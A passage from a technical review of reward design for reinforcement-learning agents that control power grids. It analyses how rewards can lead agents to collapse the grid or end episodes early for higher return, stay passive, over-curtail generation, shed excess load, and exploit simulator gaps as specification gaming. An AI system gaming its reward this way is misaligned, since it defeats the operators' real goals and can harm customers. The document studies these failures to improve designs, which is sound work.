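Without a terminal penalty, an agent that collapsed the grid on the first step would have scored 0 and beaten all four. With the penalty, a collapse on the first day takes at least 12,000 points off a run's score, so the best trained agents must have kept the grid running. Henry and Ernst didn't try a smaller penalty, so it is unclear whether the agents needed one that large.

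A penalty of 200 would be enough to make an immediate collapse score lower than any return in the table. But an untrained agent might break limits so often that it receives −100 at almost every step. Three such steps total −300, which is worse than collapsing immediately, so with a penalty of only 200 the agent could learn to collapse the grid before it learned to run it.

In another 2021 paper on Gym-ANM, Henry and Ernst describe the trained agents' performance as "near-optimal". That seems generous, since SAC's discounted cost was almost four times that of the planner with perfect forecasts.

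### When survival is worth too much

A designer who removes the incentive to collapse the grid can easily make survival worth more than any running cost. A constant bonus per step doesn't by itself make the agent ignore costs, because two policies that both survive the week receive the same bonuses and their rewards differ only by their costs. But if an expensive policy is also very slightly safer, a large bonus can make it the higher-reward choice despite the extra cost.

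The earlier one-hour blackout of the city cost €1.5 million, or €125,000 per five-minute step. If the designer sets the offset C to that step cost and γ = 0.99, losing the offset forever lowers the agent's discounted return by €12.5 million. A blackout would have to last 100 steps, or more than eight hours, to cost that much. The reward therefore overstates the cost of a one-hour blackout about eightfold.

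In the two-plant example, the most expensive secure dispatch costs €250 more per step than the cheapest. At €12.5 million per blackout, the agent should choose the expensive dispatch if it prevents at least one blackout every 174 days. At €1.5 million, it would have to prevent one every 21 days. The discount factor causes this eightfold increase in caution, whether or not anyone intends it.

*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses a reward designed to prioritise survival. The reward favours taking no action, penalises arbitrary changes and grows logarithmically over time, so that sustained survival counts for more than short-term rewards. This priority is reasonable for extreme events, but an agent for everyday operation should probably give more weight to line use or economic efficiency, which the paper mentions as an option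 for other applications.

Large survival rewards can also make it hard for an agent to learn to cut costs. Under the reward of Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues, cutting losses from 3 to 2 per cent raises the step reward from 0.97 to 0.98, an increase of about 1 per cent. SMAAC-2021 subtracts 0.9 from this step reward, so the same improvement raises its reward from 0.07 to 0.08, an increase of 14 per cent. Its reward is still positive when losses are below 10 per cent, so it is a good compromise.

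Positive step rewards are the wrong choice for tasks that should end. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses negative rewards for a landing task because episodes there usually end in success. Similarly, if an agent restoring power after an outage earned a bonus for every step, it could gain by leaving the last switch open to prolong the episode.

### A time limit is not a collapse

Episodes also end when the simulator runs out of data or reaches a preset number of steps. The grid has not failed in these cases, and training code that does not distinguish them from failures can distort what the agent learns.

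Most algorithms learn by updating an estimate of each state's value, the return the agent can expect from there. The target is the reward for the current step plus the discount factor γ times the estimated value of the next state. After a collapse there are no more rewards, so the next state's value is 0. When an episode stops at a time limit, the grid would have kept running, so the algorithm should still use its estimate of the next state's value.

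With a reward of 0.98 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a grid that stays healthy has a discounted return of about 98. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues limit training episodes to three days, start them on different days of the scenario and treat the end of a scenario as a terminal state. If training code gives every ending a value of 0, the target for the last step of a successful episode is 0.98 instead of about 98, as if a blackout had followed. Their agents don't receive the time as an input, so the same healthy state can appear with either target. With negative rewards, the same error makes the states just before the time limit look better than they are.

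Grid2Op lets a reward function distinguish a completed scenario from an episode that ended early. According to RTE, the function receives one flag for the end of an episode and another for an error in the power-flow calculation. If the episode is over and there was no error, the agent has completed the scenario.

Ignoring all endings creates a different problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) removes the end-of-episode signal for game-playing agents rewarded only for exploring, so death becomes an ordinary transition. This suits the study's purpose because the signal would leak information about how to score well.

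In a grid simulator, the same method could encourage an agent to cause a blackout, because the next state it sees is a fresh scenario. Suppose a stressed grid at 98 per cent loading earns 0.04 per step, and a fresh one at 90 per cent earns 1.1. With γ = 0.99, continuing to run the stressed grid is worth about 4 points. A blackout with a penalty of 10 is worth about 99 points, because the agent includes the future rewards from the fresh grid. The blackout therefore has the higher value, even though every step without one earns a positive reward.

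*DERAIL* (2020) includes a simple test for errors of this kind. The agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or step into a third state that ends the episode. All rewards are +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well with −1 and badly with +1, and one biased towards long episodes does the reverse.

### Evidence from trained agents

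No published study appears to have documented a trained agent collapsing the grid because doing so gave a higher reward. The argument that this could happen rests on the warning from Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues and on arithmetic.

Short episodes alone wouldn't prove that an agent is ending them early to get a higher reward. The first agent that Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues trained also failed early, but it was rewarded for surviving, so the cause was poor learning.

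The effect is well documented outside power grids. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that idealised agents seek termination when their rewards are negative and avoid it when they are positive. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to imitate human movement, discourages falls by ending the episode when a character falls and giving it zero reward for the remaining time. This also keeps the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground. Ending a grid episode at the blackout similarly keeps the data from filling up with post-blackout states.

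The clearest observed cases come from *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020). Its agents learn from demonstrations, and a second network sets their reward based on how closely they match the demonstrator. When that reward was always positive, the agents failed the task in every environment and ran each episode to the time limit. When it was always negative, they did well in environments where only success could end an episode early. In GoToDoor, a task that can also end in other ways, they had shorter episodes than agents with a mixed-sign reward but succeeded less often.

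As in GoToDoor, a power grid episode can end in many ways, most of them failures. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues call the large number of terminal states the main challenge of this type of system. An untrained grid agent therefore constantly causes collapses and would have many chances to learn that they stop the penalties. Nobody has reported an agent that learned this, most likely because the survival, margin and energy-loss rewards used to train many published agents are almost never negative while the grid is running.

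## Why do some agents learn to do nothing, and when is that a fault?

Most of the time, a grid needs no intervention. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019), an analysis of the first L2RPN competition, reports that overloads appeared about 3 per cent of the time with an agent that never acts, and that this agent did much better than one that acted at random.

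An agent that learns by trial and error therefore sees plenty of early evidence that it should leave the grid alone. Doing nothing is good enough in about 97 steps out of 100. In the other three, most actions don't help. If 2 of 50 available actions relieve an overload, 24 out of 25 random tries fail, and a bad one may disconnect a customer and end the episode. Until the agent has tried the two useful actions often enough, acting looks worse than waiting. Van der Sar and colleagues report that BDQN-2024 was built to correct this kind of imbalance in the training data, which its designers found degrades an agent's performance.

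Timing adds to the problem, because an action usually lowers the reward at first and raises it only later. In the four-substation ring, splitting substation B lowers the margin reward immediately, but the benefit comes two steps later, when line A–B would otherwise have tripped. A repair that takes two actions is even harder to learn, because if the first action brings a line from 140 to 110 per cent of its limit, the margin reward for that line stays at zero. Marot and colleagues note that their competition score had this flaw as a training signal, and that one of the winning teams trained on its own reward, which strongly penalised overloads.

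### Why operators also prefer to leave the grid alone

Human operators have good reasons to avoid unnecessary switching. Marchesini and colleagues report in RL2Grid that operators prefer to keep the starting topology under normal conditions, and that experts still debate how often a component can be switched without degrading the equipment. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent that won the 2022 L2RPN competition. It reports that the default layout, with every substation fully connected, is rather resilient, and that running the agent is "neither necessary nor desirable" in most time steps.

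An unnecessary action can also block a necessary one. In the 2019 competition, an agent that switched a line or substation could not switch it again for the next three steps, or 15 minutes. If it rearranged a substation to gain a little spare capacity, it could not rearrange that substation again when a line overloaded during that time.

The organisers therefore tested for overreaction. One test scenario had no overloads at all, to catch agents that act at random. In others, the overloads disappeared without any intervention.

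Doing nothing is a fault if the grid collapses or lines stay overloaded and an available action would have prevented that. Researchers can establish this by replaying the same hours with that action, but not by counting how often the agent acts.

### A bonus for doing nothing

Some designers reward inaction directly. LJNAgent-2024, which won the 2023 competition, receives the maximum-loading reward plus 4 points whenever it does nothing. The maximum-loading reward can't exceed 2.

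Suppose the most heavily loaded line is at 120 per cent and one action would bring it down to 80 per cent. Doing nothing earns 2 − 2.4 + 4 = 3.6 points, while the repair earns 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. But if the repair lasts, the agent can do nothing on a healthy grid from the next step on and earn 5.2 points each time:

| Total after | Repair, then do nothing | Do nothing throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.2 | 3.6 |
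| 2 steps | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| 3 steps | 11.6 | 10.8 |

The repair is ahead by the third step. If the overload returned on that step, the totals would be 10.0 and 10.8, and doing nothing would still be ahead.

Paying 4 points for inaction is equivalent to paying 4 points at every step and charging 4 for each action. Let G be the improvement in the maximum-loading reward that a repair brings at each step, which is 1.6 in this example. With a discount factor γ, a permanent repair pays when

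G / (1 − γ) > 4.

The result depends heavily on the size of the repair:

| Loading before and after | G | Steps until the repair is ahead | Smallest γ at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120% to 80% | 1.6 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 100% to 90% | 1.1 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 105% to 98% | 0.14 | 29 | 0.97 |
| 90% to 80% | 0.1 | 41 | 0.98 |

The last row shows what an operator would want, because moving a line from 90 to 80 per cent isn't worth a switching action unless the improvement lasts for hours. The third row looks more worrying, because an agent with γ = 0.9 would leave a line overloaded at 105 per cent.

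However, the table assumes that the overload can continue forever, whereas Grid2Op disconnects a line on its third overloaded step. If this collapses the grid, the agent receives LJNAgent-2024's penalty of −10 and loses about 4 points at every later step. Clearing the 105 per cent overload then gives the higher return for any γ above about 0.47. The bonus is therefore harmless when the agent looks at least a few steps ahead and waiting has its consequences within that time. It can still prevent a useful repair if the grid survives the loss of the line, because the agent may then collect the bonus on a weakened grid.

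A short-sighted agent, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, does nothing on an overloaded grid whenever the highest loading, ρ, is below 200 per cent. Doing nothing earns 6 − 2ρ, while any other action earns at most 2. A far-sighted agent can behave the same way early in training, before it has learned how much future reward a healthy grid brings.

According to van der Sar and colleagues, the final version of LJNAgent-2024 acts only when a line reaches 99 per cent of its limit. This threshold already prevents needless switching on a healthy grid, so the bonus can affect the final agent's choices only when a line is near or above its limit, when inaction is most dangerous. The survey gives no threshold for the training stage that uses this reward, so the bonus may have been more useful there.

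The agent's competition win suggests that the bonus did not make it dangerously passive. But the agent also simulates actions and uses a conventional optimiser for redispatch, which could correct a passive policy. The trap has so far been shown only by arithmetic.

### The dual-policy agent

In addition to its logarithmic survival reward, the agent in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* receives a large reward at each step for taking no action, a much smaller reward for a minimal action, or a penalty for any other action. It also loses a fixed amount for each line loaded above a set threshold.

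The researchers tried several rewards and found that a fairly conservative policy survived longest, even though they had designed the agent for extreme events. The agent has two separately trained policies. A general policy controls the grid until any line passes the loading threshold, and then a critical policy takes over. Both can act, so the threshold doesn't force the agent to do nothing.

The test used a 14-substation grid with 25 per cent more load than usual. Up to five lines failed at the start, and a simulated opponent then attacked at every step, targeting heavily loaded lines. The average survival scores were:

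| Initial line failures | With the agent | Without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.10 | 70.20 |
| 2 | 98.97 | 37.45 |
| 3 | 99.05 | 15.28 |
| 4 | 99.13 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 99.11 | 0.93 |

An agent that had learned only to collect the inaction bonus would have scored the same as no agent. This agent scored differently, so it hadn't learned only to do nothing. It is unclear whether the bonus helped, because the researchers published no values for the action rewards and no results without those rewards. Oddly, the agent also survived better after five initial failures than after one, and the researchers don't explain why.

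The researchers saw harmful passivity in an earlier version of the agent, which they had trained to minimise cascading failures, where the loss of one line overloads the next. That agent often let a single catastrophic failure bring down the whole grid, which stopped further failures from accumulating. This is the closest published example of an agent benefiting from an early collapse. The researchers describe it only briefly and report no returns, so it is unclear how much the agent gained. When they made survival the priority instead, cascading failures also fell greatly.

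### Making inaction a fixed rule

Most designers use an activation threshold to determine when the agent idles, rather than letting the agent decide. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that most successful methods intervene only in hazardous situations.

RL2Grid includes an idle rule of this kind, with a threshold of 95 per cent, and Marchesini and colleagues trained agents with and without it. The table shows the average share of the month for which each agent kept the grid running, first without the rule and then with it:

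| Grid | DQN | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.07 → 0.86 | 0.74 → 0.99 | 0.17 → 0.56 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and attacks | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.06 → 0.17 | 0.01 → 0.10 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.06 → 0.17 | 0.07 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, attacks and batteries | 0.07 → 0.19 | 0.04 → 0.18 | 0.01 → 0.15 |

The agents with the rule did better in every case, although they completed considerably fewer training steps within each run's 48-hour limit. These results suggest that agents find it hard to learn when to leave the grid alone. A month has about 8,000 steps, so an agent that correctly does nothing in 99 per cent of them still makes about 80 unnecessary changes. If each change had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing the grid, the agent would complete the month only about 45 per cent of the time.

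Without the rule, the weaker agents probably acted too much or chose bad actions. In a later test on two years of data, an agent that never acts kept the 14-substation grid running for 18 per cent of the time. Doing nothing would not explain DQN's much lower 7 per cent, although the two figures come from different test runs.

The rule helped much less on the larger grids, where no agent using it survived even a fifth of the month. The rule determines when the agent acts, but the agent still has to find a useful action.

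Marchesini and colleagues also tested a rule that restores the original topology whenever all lines are below 95 per cent. The rule did better than idling in every case on the larger grids but worse on the smallest, where SAC's survival fell from 0.56 to 0.16.

In the four-substation ring, the most heavily loaded line is at 90 per cent after the split, so the restoration rule would undo the split and bring back the 110 per cent overload. De Mol and colleagues reduce this risk by restoring the topology only between 3 and 6 in the morning, when demand is low, and only if every line stays below 90 per cent in a simulation.

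### What a threshold can miss

The final agents in the survey use thresholds from 60 to 100 per cent, mostly 90 per cent or higher. A high threshold avoids needless switching but leaves little time for a repair that takes several steps. HUGO-2024 uses a lower threshold of 85 per cent for the part of the agent that steers the grid towards a chosen topology, because reaching it often takes several actions. Some other agents simulate one step of doing nothing and compare the predicted loading with the threshold, which gives them an earlier warning.

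A loading threshold can also miss a serious risk. After the split in the ring, no line is loaded above 90 per cent, so a 95 per cent threshold is not reached, although the 90 MW feeder now depends on line A–B alone. The agent therefore never gets a chance to fix this, however well trained it is. Dorfer and colleagues note that their safety check can include an n-1 analysis, which would detect the problem.

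The training code also has to handle the rewards from idle steps correctly. De Mol and colleagues add them up and pass the total to the agent's training when a line next exceeds the threshold, so an action that keeps the grid safe for hours receives more reward than one that works for ten minutes. If a programmer discarded those rewards instead, an agent that received 0.5 per step with a line at 97 per cent would stop receiving that reward once it brought the line below the threshold, and it might learn to keep the line just above the threshold. This is a hypothetical example based on arithmetic, and nobody has reported the behaviour in a trained agent.

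Dorfer and colleagues avoid the problem differently. Their agent searches through possible sequences of actions and picks the action that keeps the grid running for the most steps, including steps that the safety check skips, so it benefits from a quiet grid only if its action keeps the grid running.

An idle rule can also prevent agents from learning. In *MARL2GRID-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) gave each of several agents its own zone of the 14-substation grid. During training with the MAPPO algorithm, the agents kept the grid running for about 84 per cent of an episode without an idle rule, but only about 20 per cent with one. An agent that never acts keeps it running for 18 per cent.

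The researchers think the rule took away too many opportunities to practise. The agents have to discover sequences of actions that work across zones, and with the rule they can experiment only when the grid is already in trouble. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it separately, for example by training without the rule and adding it afterwards. Several single-agent designs use different thresholds in training and deployment. Binbinchen-2020 trained its final policy with a threshold of 90 per cent and deployed it with one of 99.9 per cent. The lower threshold gave the policy more situations to learn from during training.

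### Agents that acted too little

The clearest evidence of passive agents comes from the 2019 competition. Marot and colleagues found that most of the leading agents took few actions, suggesting that they acted to avoid overloads but not to improve the flows otherwise. For comparison, the researchers used full knowledge of the future to calculate a near-optimal sequence of actions for each test scenario. These sequences contained an action every two to three steps, or every 10 to 15 minutes.

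They then rescaled the scores so that doing nothing earned 0 and the calculated sequence earned 100. One winning team's agent, which did nothing while every line was below 80 per cent, averaged about 72 over the ten scenarios. An expert system that acted almost continuously averaged about 43 and failed one scenario. It switched back and forth when the grid was heavily loaded, and Marot and colleagues suspect that its own actions caused some of the overloads.

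The cautious agent missed more than a quarter of the possible improvement but still did far better than the busy one. Its inaction was a weakness under the competition score, which did not penalize switching. An operator who has to consider equipment wear might well prefer the cautious agent to one that acts every ten minutes.

The scoring also encouraged caution. A collapse reduced the score for the whole scenario to zero, so an action that raised it by 1 per cent wasn't worth a 2 per cent risk of collapse. The participants knew that a single collapse could stop them from winning, and at least one team made caution an explicit rule. Learning therefore explains only part of why the agents took so few actions.

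*MARL2GRID-TR* contains a possible case of learned passivity. A single PPO agent that controlled the whole 14-substation grid kept the topology closer to its starting layout than the MAPPO agents did and left smaller margins on the lines. In the two-year test, it survived 38 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for MAPPO. But the distance from the starting layout does not show how often the agent acted, and the PPO agent may simply have made poor changes.

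The storage agent that Kang and colleagues trained with a high penalty is a clearer example from outside topology control, because it let surplus energy go unused when it could have stored it.

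## When do agents curtail generation or shed load more than the grid needs?

Curtailment and load shedding can relieve almost any overload because they reduce the power that has to cross the grid. An agent is likely to overuse them if the reward doesn't penalize them, or penalizes them less than the alternatives. In the earlier example, the shedding weight of 45 was too low, so cutting off the city incurred a smaller penalty than running its local plant.

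In the four-substation ring, shifting 20 MW from the wind farm to the gas plant brings line A–B down to its limit. A survival reward is the same whether the agent shifts 20 MW or 100 MW, so the agent has no reason to stop at 20. The margin reward favors a larger shift because it increases with spare capacity on every line. It peaks at 70 MW, with 2.75 points per step compared with 2.50 at 20 MW.

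Penalizing curtailment doesn't solve this by itself. A penalty of 0.01 points per megawatt would remove the incentive to shift more than 20 MW, but it would also lower the score for the 20 MW shift to 2.30. Leaving the line overloaded scores higher in that step, at 2.47, because the margin reward has no penalty for overloads. A designer therefore has to set the curtailment and overload penalties together. Gym-ANM's reward, for example, penalizes both.

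### The 2022 L2RPN baseline

Serré and colleagues trained an agent without penalizing curtailment, as a baseline for participants in the 2022 L2RPN competition. The agent controls 42 renewable plants and 7 batteries. Hand-written rules reconnect lines where possible and keep the agent idle while every line is below a threshold. Otherwise, a neural network trained with PPO controls curtailment and the batteries. The agent can't regroup substations, so it may have to curtail where another agent could have used a switch.

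The training reward is 0 at every step until the episode ends, when it equals the fraction of the scenario that the agent survived. The competition ranks the agent partly on operating costs, which this reward leaves out.

Serré and colleagues observed that their agents had trouble producing smooth actions. The agents changed many generators at once, which often broke a simulator constraint and caused an early game over. The ramp limits described earlier are a likely reason, since cutting even 5 MW at each of 42 plants forces other plants to supply 210 MW within five minutes.

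The researchers therefore added a rule that limits the size of each action. They first set its margin to 60, a medium value, and found that an idle threshold of 99 per cent loading worked best. They then kept that threshold and varied the margin, and 60 worked best. They never searched both settings together, so another pair might do better.

The agent trained without this rule, and the simulator trimmed any order that was too large. The competition doesn't allow this because agents can't change the simulator there. The trimming may have encouraged the oversized orders, since an order far above the feasible limit had the same effect as one at the limit. The idle threshold in training was also only 20 per cent, so the neural network was probably in control most of the time, including when the grid needed no help.

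The best agent scored 26.80 on the test scenarios and 22.46 on the validation scenarios that the researchers used for tuning. An agent that never acts scores 0, so the best agent clearly helped the grid, and its behaviour wouldn't be hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

The score is a poor measure of wasted energy, though, because it depends mostly on blackouts. In the ring, at equal prices, an agent could spend a week curtailing six times as much wind as the overload requires and still score better than one whose grid collapses after a day.

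The baseline's orders were too large and too sudden, but this doesn't establish that it curtailed too much over a whole scenario. Serré and colleagues don't report how much energy it curtailed or how much would have been enough. The oversized orders don't look like gaming, since most of them probably shortened the episode and lowered the reward.

The reward does contain a different incentive, which is to end the episode early. Serré and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999. Halfway through a week, an immediate game over earns 0.50, while the reward of 1 for finishing the week is still 1,008 steps away and is worth only 0.36 after discounting. From about step 1,000 onwards, ending the episode at once gives the highest return. An oversized curtailment order would be an easy way to end it, but the agent couldn't have learned this in training because the simulator trimmed such orders. The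 argument for this incentive rests only on arithmetic, and nothing in the results suggests that the agent ended episodes on purpose.

### Any curtailment beats any violation

Wolf, Böttcher and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Curative Curtailment with Partial Measurement Availability*, did put a price on curtailment. Their agent relieves violations on a real low-voltage grid in northern Germany, using simulated production and demand. Only 7 per cent of the nodes have meters and adjustable equipment. If the power-flow calculation finds a solution, the reward is:

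- R = −min(V/s + L, 1), if the grid breaks any limit;
- R = 1 − C/s, otherwise.

V is the largest voltage deviation outside the permitted band, L is the largest overload as a fraction of the line's limit, and C is the average power curtailed per controllable plant. The scale s is the average range over which the plants can adjust their output, multiplied by a factor λ greater than 1.

Since C can't exceed the average range, C/s is at most 1/λ. Every action that leaves no violation therefore has a positive reward, and every action that leaves one has a negative reward. With λ = 2, for example, the rewards are:

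| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No violation, nothing curtailed | 1.00 |
| No violation, 20% of the range curtailed | 0.90 |
| No violation, everything curtailed | 0.50 |
| Worst line at 100.1% of its limit | −0.001 |
| Worst line at 150% of its limit | −0.50 |

Under this reward, curtailing every plant to the maximum scores higher than leaving one line 0.1 per cent above its limit. An operator would be unlikely to make that trade-off, because a slight overload for a quarter of an hour does little harm.

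The agent can curtail more than the grid needs because it can't see most of the grid. If it could determine exactly how much curtailment was enough, it would have no reason to exceed that amount, because every extra kilowatt lowers the reward. Suppose that, given what the agent can observe, curtailing 20 per cent of the range leaves a small chance of a slight violation, and curtailing 30 per cent leaves none. With λ = 2, curtailing 30 per cent gives a certain reward of 0.85, while curtailing 20 per cent gives 0.90 if there is no violation and about 0 if there is. Curtailing 30 per cent therefore has the higher expected reward if the chance of a violation is above 5.6 per cent. With λ = 10, that threshold falls to about 1 per cent, so a larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

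The formula also mixes units, because s is a power and V is a voltage. If the plants have an average range of 10 kW and λ = 2, then s is 20 in kilowatts but 0.02 in megawatts. A voltage outside its band by 1 per cent of nominal then adds 0.0005 to the penalty if s is in kilowatts, or 0.5 if it is in megawatts. The choice of unit doesn't change the preference for violation-free actions, but it determines which violation the agent tries to reduce first when it can't remove them all.

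Wolf and colleagues tested the agent on 20,453 situations, 7,041 of which had at least one violation. The agent removed all of the violations except for 22 overloads, where it recognised the problem but curtailed too little. (They give the success rate on overloads as 98.8 per cent, but 22 failures out of 6,617 would make it 99.7.)

Wolf and colleagues compared their reinforcement learning agent with a conventional optimiser that finds the cheapest curtailment within all limits. The optimiser curtailed just enough to bring the most heavily loaded equipment to 100 per cent of its limit. The agent curtailed more, and the excess grew as more adjustable power became available. It also curtailed when there was no violation in 25 per cent more cases than the optimiser, although the amounts were minimal. They show the excess only in plots and give no total in kilowatt-hours.

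This is an observed case of over-curtailment. The comparison with the smallest sufficient amount is fairly direct, but not entirely fair, because the optimiser had far more measurements than the agent. The excess isn't clearly gaming, since the optimiser's solutions would have earned a higher reward than the agent's. It could come from imperfect learning or from the caution that the reward encourages when the agent can't see the whole grid.

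### Paying for renewable energy used

A designer can also reward the agent for the renewable energy it uses. *Real-time scheduling of renewable power systems through planning-based reinforcement learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to run a simulated grid based on a Chinese province, with 54 generators, 17 of them renewable. Every five minutes, the agent sets the generators' output and decides which thermal plants to start or stop. One part of its reward is the renewable power used divided by the renewable power available. Other parts cover line loading, voltage, reactive power, operating cost and the balance between production and demand.

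They compared their own agent, GridZero, which plans ahead by searching through possible future actions, with an agent trained with SAC. They also ran a conventional optimiser that schedules the thermal plants a day in advance. The results for a day with up to 60 per cent renewable generation were:

| Controller | Renewable energy used | Operating cost | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridZero | 95% | 39,785 | 628.3 |
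| Day-ahead optimiser | 89% | 41,237 | – |
| SAC | 55% | 51,135 | 256.8 |

The SAC agent wasted 45 per cent of the available renewable energy, and GridZero's result shows that at least 40 percentage points of this were unnecessary. The SAC agent also had more overloaded lines on average than GridZero, so the extra curtailment didn't make the grid safer.

The SAC agent curtailed so much because it kept too many thermal plants running. A thermal plant can't go below its minimum output, typically half its maximum, so ten running plants of 100 MW each produce at least 500 MW, which leaves less demand for wind and solar to meet. Once the agent starts a plant, the plant must also stay on for at least 40 steps, or more than three hours, so an unnecessary start keeps causing curtailment.

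The SAC agent's excess curtailment reflects poor learning, not gaming. The agent earned less than half of GridZero's reward and was penalized for both the wasted energy and the higher operating cost. Penalizing curtailment doesn't help much if the agent fails to learn which of its earlier decisions caused it.

Using a ratio also makes the penalty per megawatt depend on how much renewable power is available. Curtailing 10 MW lowers this part of the reward by 0.10 when 100 MW is available, but by only 0.01 when 1,000 MW is available. The penalty per megawatt is therefore smallest on windy, sunny days, when an agent is most likely to curtail.

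The line-loading part of the reward has the opposite effect. It counts every loading above 1 as 1, so bringing a line from 120 to 100 per cent of its limit earns nothing from this part, while the curtailment needed to do so lowers the renewable part. If other lines and later consequences are ignored, the agent would score higher by leaving the overload alone. A reward for renewable use can therefore lead to too little curtailment unless the reward also actually penalises overloads.

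### Shedding load to restore the voltage

Load shedding is most useful when the voltage is about to collapse. Air conditioner motors can stall during a short circuit and hold the voltage down for several seconds after it ends. Grid companies usually protect against this with relays, devices at each substation that cut off a fixed share of the load if the voltage stays too low for too long. The relays don't coordinate, so they can cut off more customers than necessary.

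Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to coordinate the shedding on a grid with 39 nodes. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent can cut off 20 per cent of the original load at any of three substations. Its reward for each step is:

- −1000, if any voltage is below 95 per cent of nominal more than 4 seconds after the fault;
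- −260 × (voltage shortfalls) − 150 × (load shed) − 3 × (invalid actions), otherwise.

The shortfalls are measured against a minimum voltage that rises from 70 per cent of nominal just after the fault to 95 per cent after 1.5 seconds. The agent gets no reward for voltages above this minimum, so it has no incentive to cut off customers just for a larger margin. An action is invalid if, for example, the agent orders more shedding at a substation with no load left.

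The late-voltage penalty of −1000 can still lead the agent to shed too much load when it is unsure how much is enough. If the formula measures load in units of 100 MW, as is common, the agent loses 1.5 points per megawatt shed. In one test case, the three substations had a combined load of about 403 MW, so the agent would lose 605 points by shedding all of it, less than it would lose from a single late-voltage penalty. Shedding one more block of 26 MW would lose it 39 points, but raises its expected reward if doing so lowers the chance of that penalty by at least 4 percentage points.

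The fixed blocks can force the agent to shed too much load, whatever the reward. In that case, one substation had a load of 200 MW, and if shedding 45 MW there had been enough, the agent would still have had to shed 80 MW. In *Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Load Shedding for Emergency Voltage Control*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020) removed this limitation by letting the agent shed any share between 0 and 20 per cent per step. They kept the form of the reward but raised the late-voltage penalty to −10,000 for a larger, 300-node grid.

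Both studies describe individual test cases in detail and compare the agent with relays. Two of the cases also include model-predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the grid to recalculate the best actions as conditions change:

| Test case | Agent's reward | MPC's reward | Relays' reward | Load shed by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 nodes, 2019 | −1,272 | −1,548 | −3,779 | 135 MW less than relays, 41 MW less than MPC |
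| 39 nodes, 2020 | −94 | – | −2,367 | About 100 MW less than relays |
| 300 nodes, 2020 | −824 | −877 | −21,902 | Least of all methods |

In all three cases, the relays cut off more load than the agent and still failed to restore the voltage in time, so shedding less than the relays is a weak test. MPC is a better comparison, but in the 2019 case its model of the air conditioners was deliberately wrong by 10 per cent, which made it shed more than it needed to. Neither study calculates the least shedding that would have met the voltage standard, so the agents could have shed too much in every case and still compared well.

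Most of the other results compare rewards rather than megawatts shed. The 2019 agent earned a higher reward than the relays in 92 per cent of the 462 test scenarios that required shedding. It beat MPC in 57 per cent of the scenarios where MPC's model was correct and in 91 per cent of those where the model was wrong. The 2020 agent beat the relays in 99 per cent of 170 scenarios on the larger grid and performed about as well as MPC.

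A higher reward doesn't necessarily mean that the agent cut off fewer customers. In the 2019 test case, the agent scored 2,507 points more than the relays. At a penalty of 1.5 points per megawatt, the 135 MW of avoided shedding accounts for only 202 of those points, and most of the rest must come from better voltages. The study attributes the agent's 277-point lead over MPC mainly to lower shedding, which would imply a penalty of up to 6.8 points per megawatt. Even at that penalty, avoided shedding would account for less than 40 per cent of the lead over the relays.

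PNNL (2019), the American national laboratory where the first agent was developed, reports that in a test environment the algorithm can reduce the number of customers affected in an emergency by 20 to 65 per cent.

Later work has concentrated on other improvements. *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Meta Reinforcement* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trains agents that adapt quickly to new grid conditions. *Efficient Learning of Power Grid Voltage Control Strategies via Model-Based Deep Reinforcement* (Hossain, 2024) reports 97.5 per cent fewer training samples and 87.7 per cent less training time on the 300-node grid. *Graph-Based Topological Embedding and Deep Reinforcement* (Wei, Chang and Zhang) does report significantly less load shedding on the 39-node grid. *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang,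 Yue and Wang, 2021) presents a reward with no weights to tune, which would remove one way of setting the penalty for shedding too low.

### When avoiding shedding leaves customers without power

A high penalty for shedding load can also leave customers without power. In *Curriculum-based Reinforcement Learning for Distribution System Critical Load Restoration*, Zhang, Eseye and colleagues (2022) studied a local network that has lost its connection to the main grid and has to restore power to important customers with its own generators and batteries. At each step, their agent earns points for every kilowatt it supplies, weighted by the customer's priority. If it cuts off load it has already restored, it loses ε times the points this load earned per step.

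The penalty is meant to keep customers from losing power again whenever a cloud passes over the solar panels. It also means that restoring a customer raises the agent's score only if the supply lasts for more than ε steps. Suppose ε = 10, each step is five minutes, and the network has enough solar power for one more customer for the next 40 minutes. Restoring that customer earns 8 steps' worth of points and then loses 10, so the agent scores higher by leaving the customer without power and the available energy unused. For someone who only needs to charge a phone or a medical device, 40 minutes of power would be much better than none.

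## Which gaps between the simulator and a real grid can an agent exploit?

An agent learns strategies that work in its simulator, but some of them would fail or cost money on a real grid. Exploiting such differences between the simulator and the grid counts as specification gaming under Krakovna and colleagues' definition.

### Open lines that count as spare capacity

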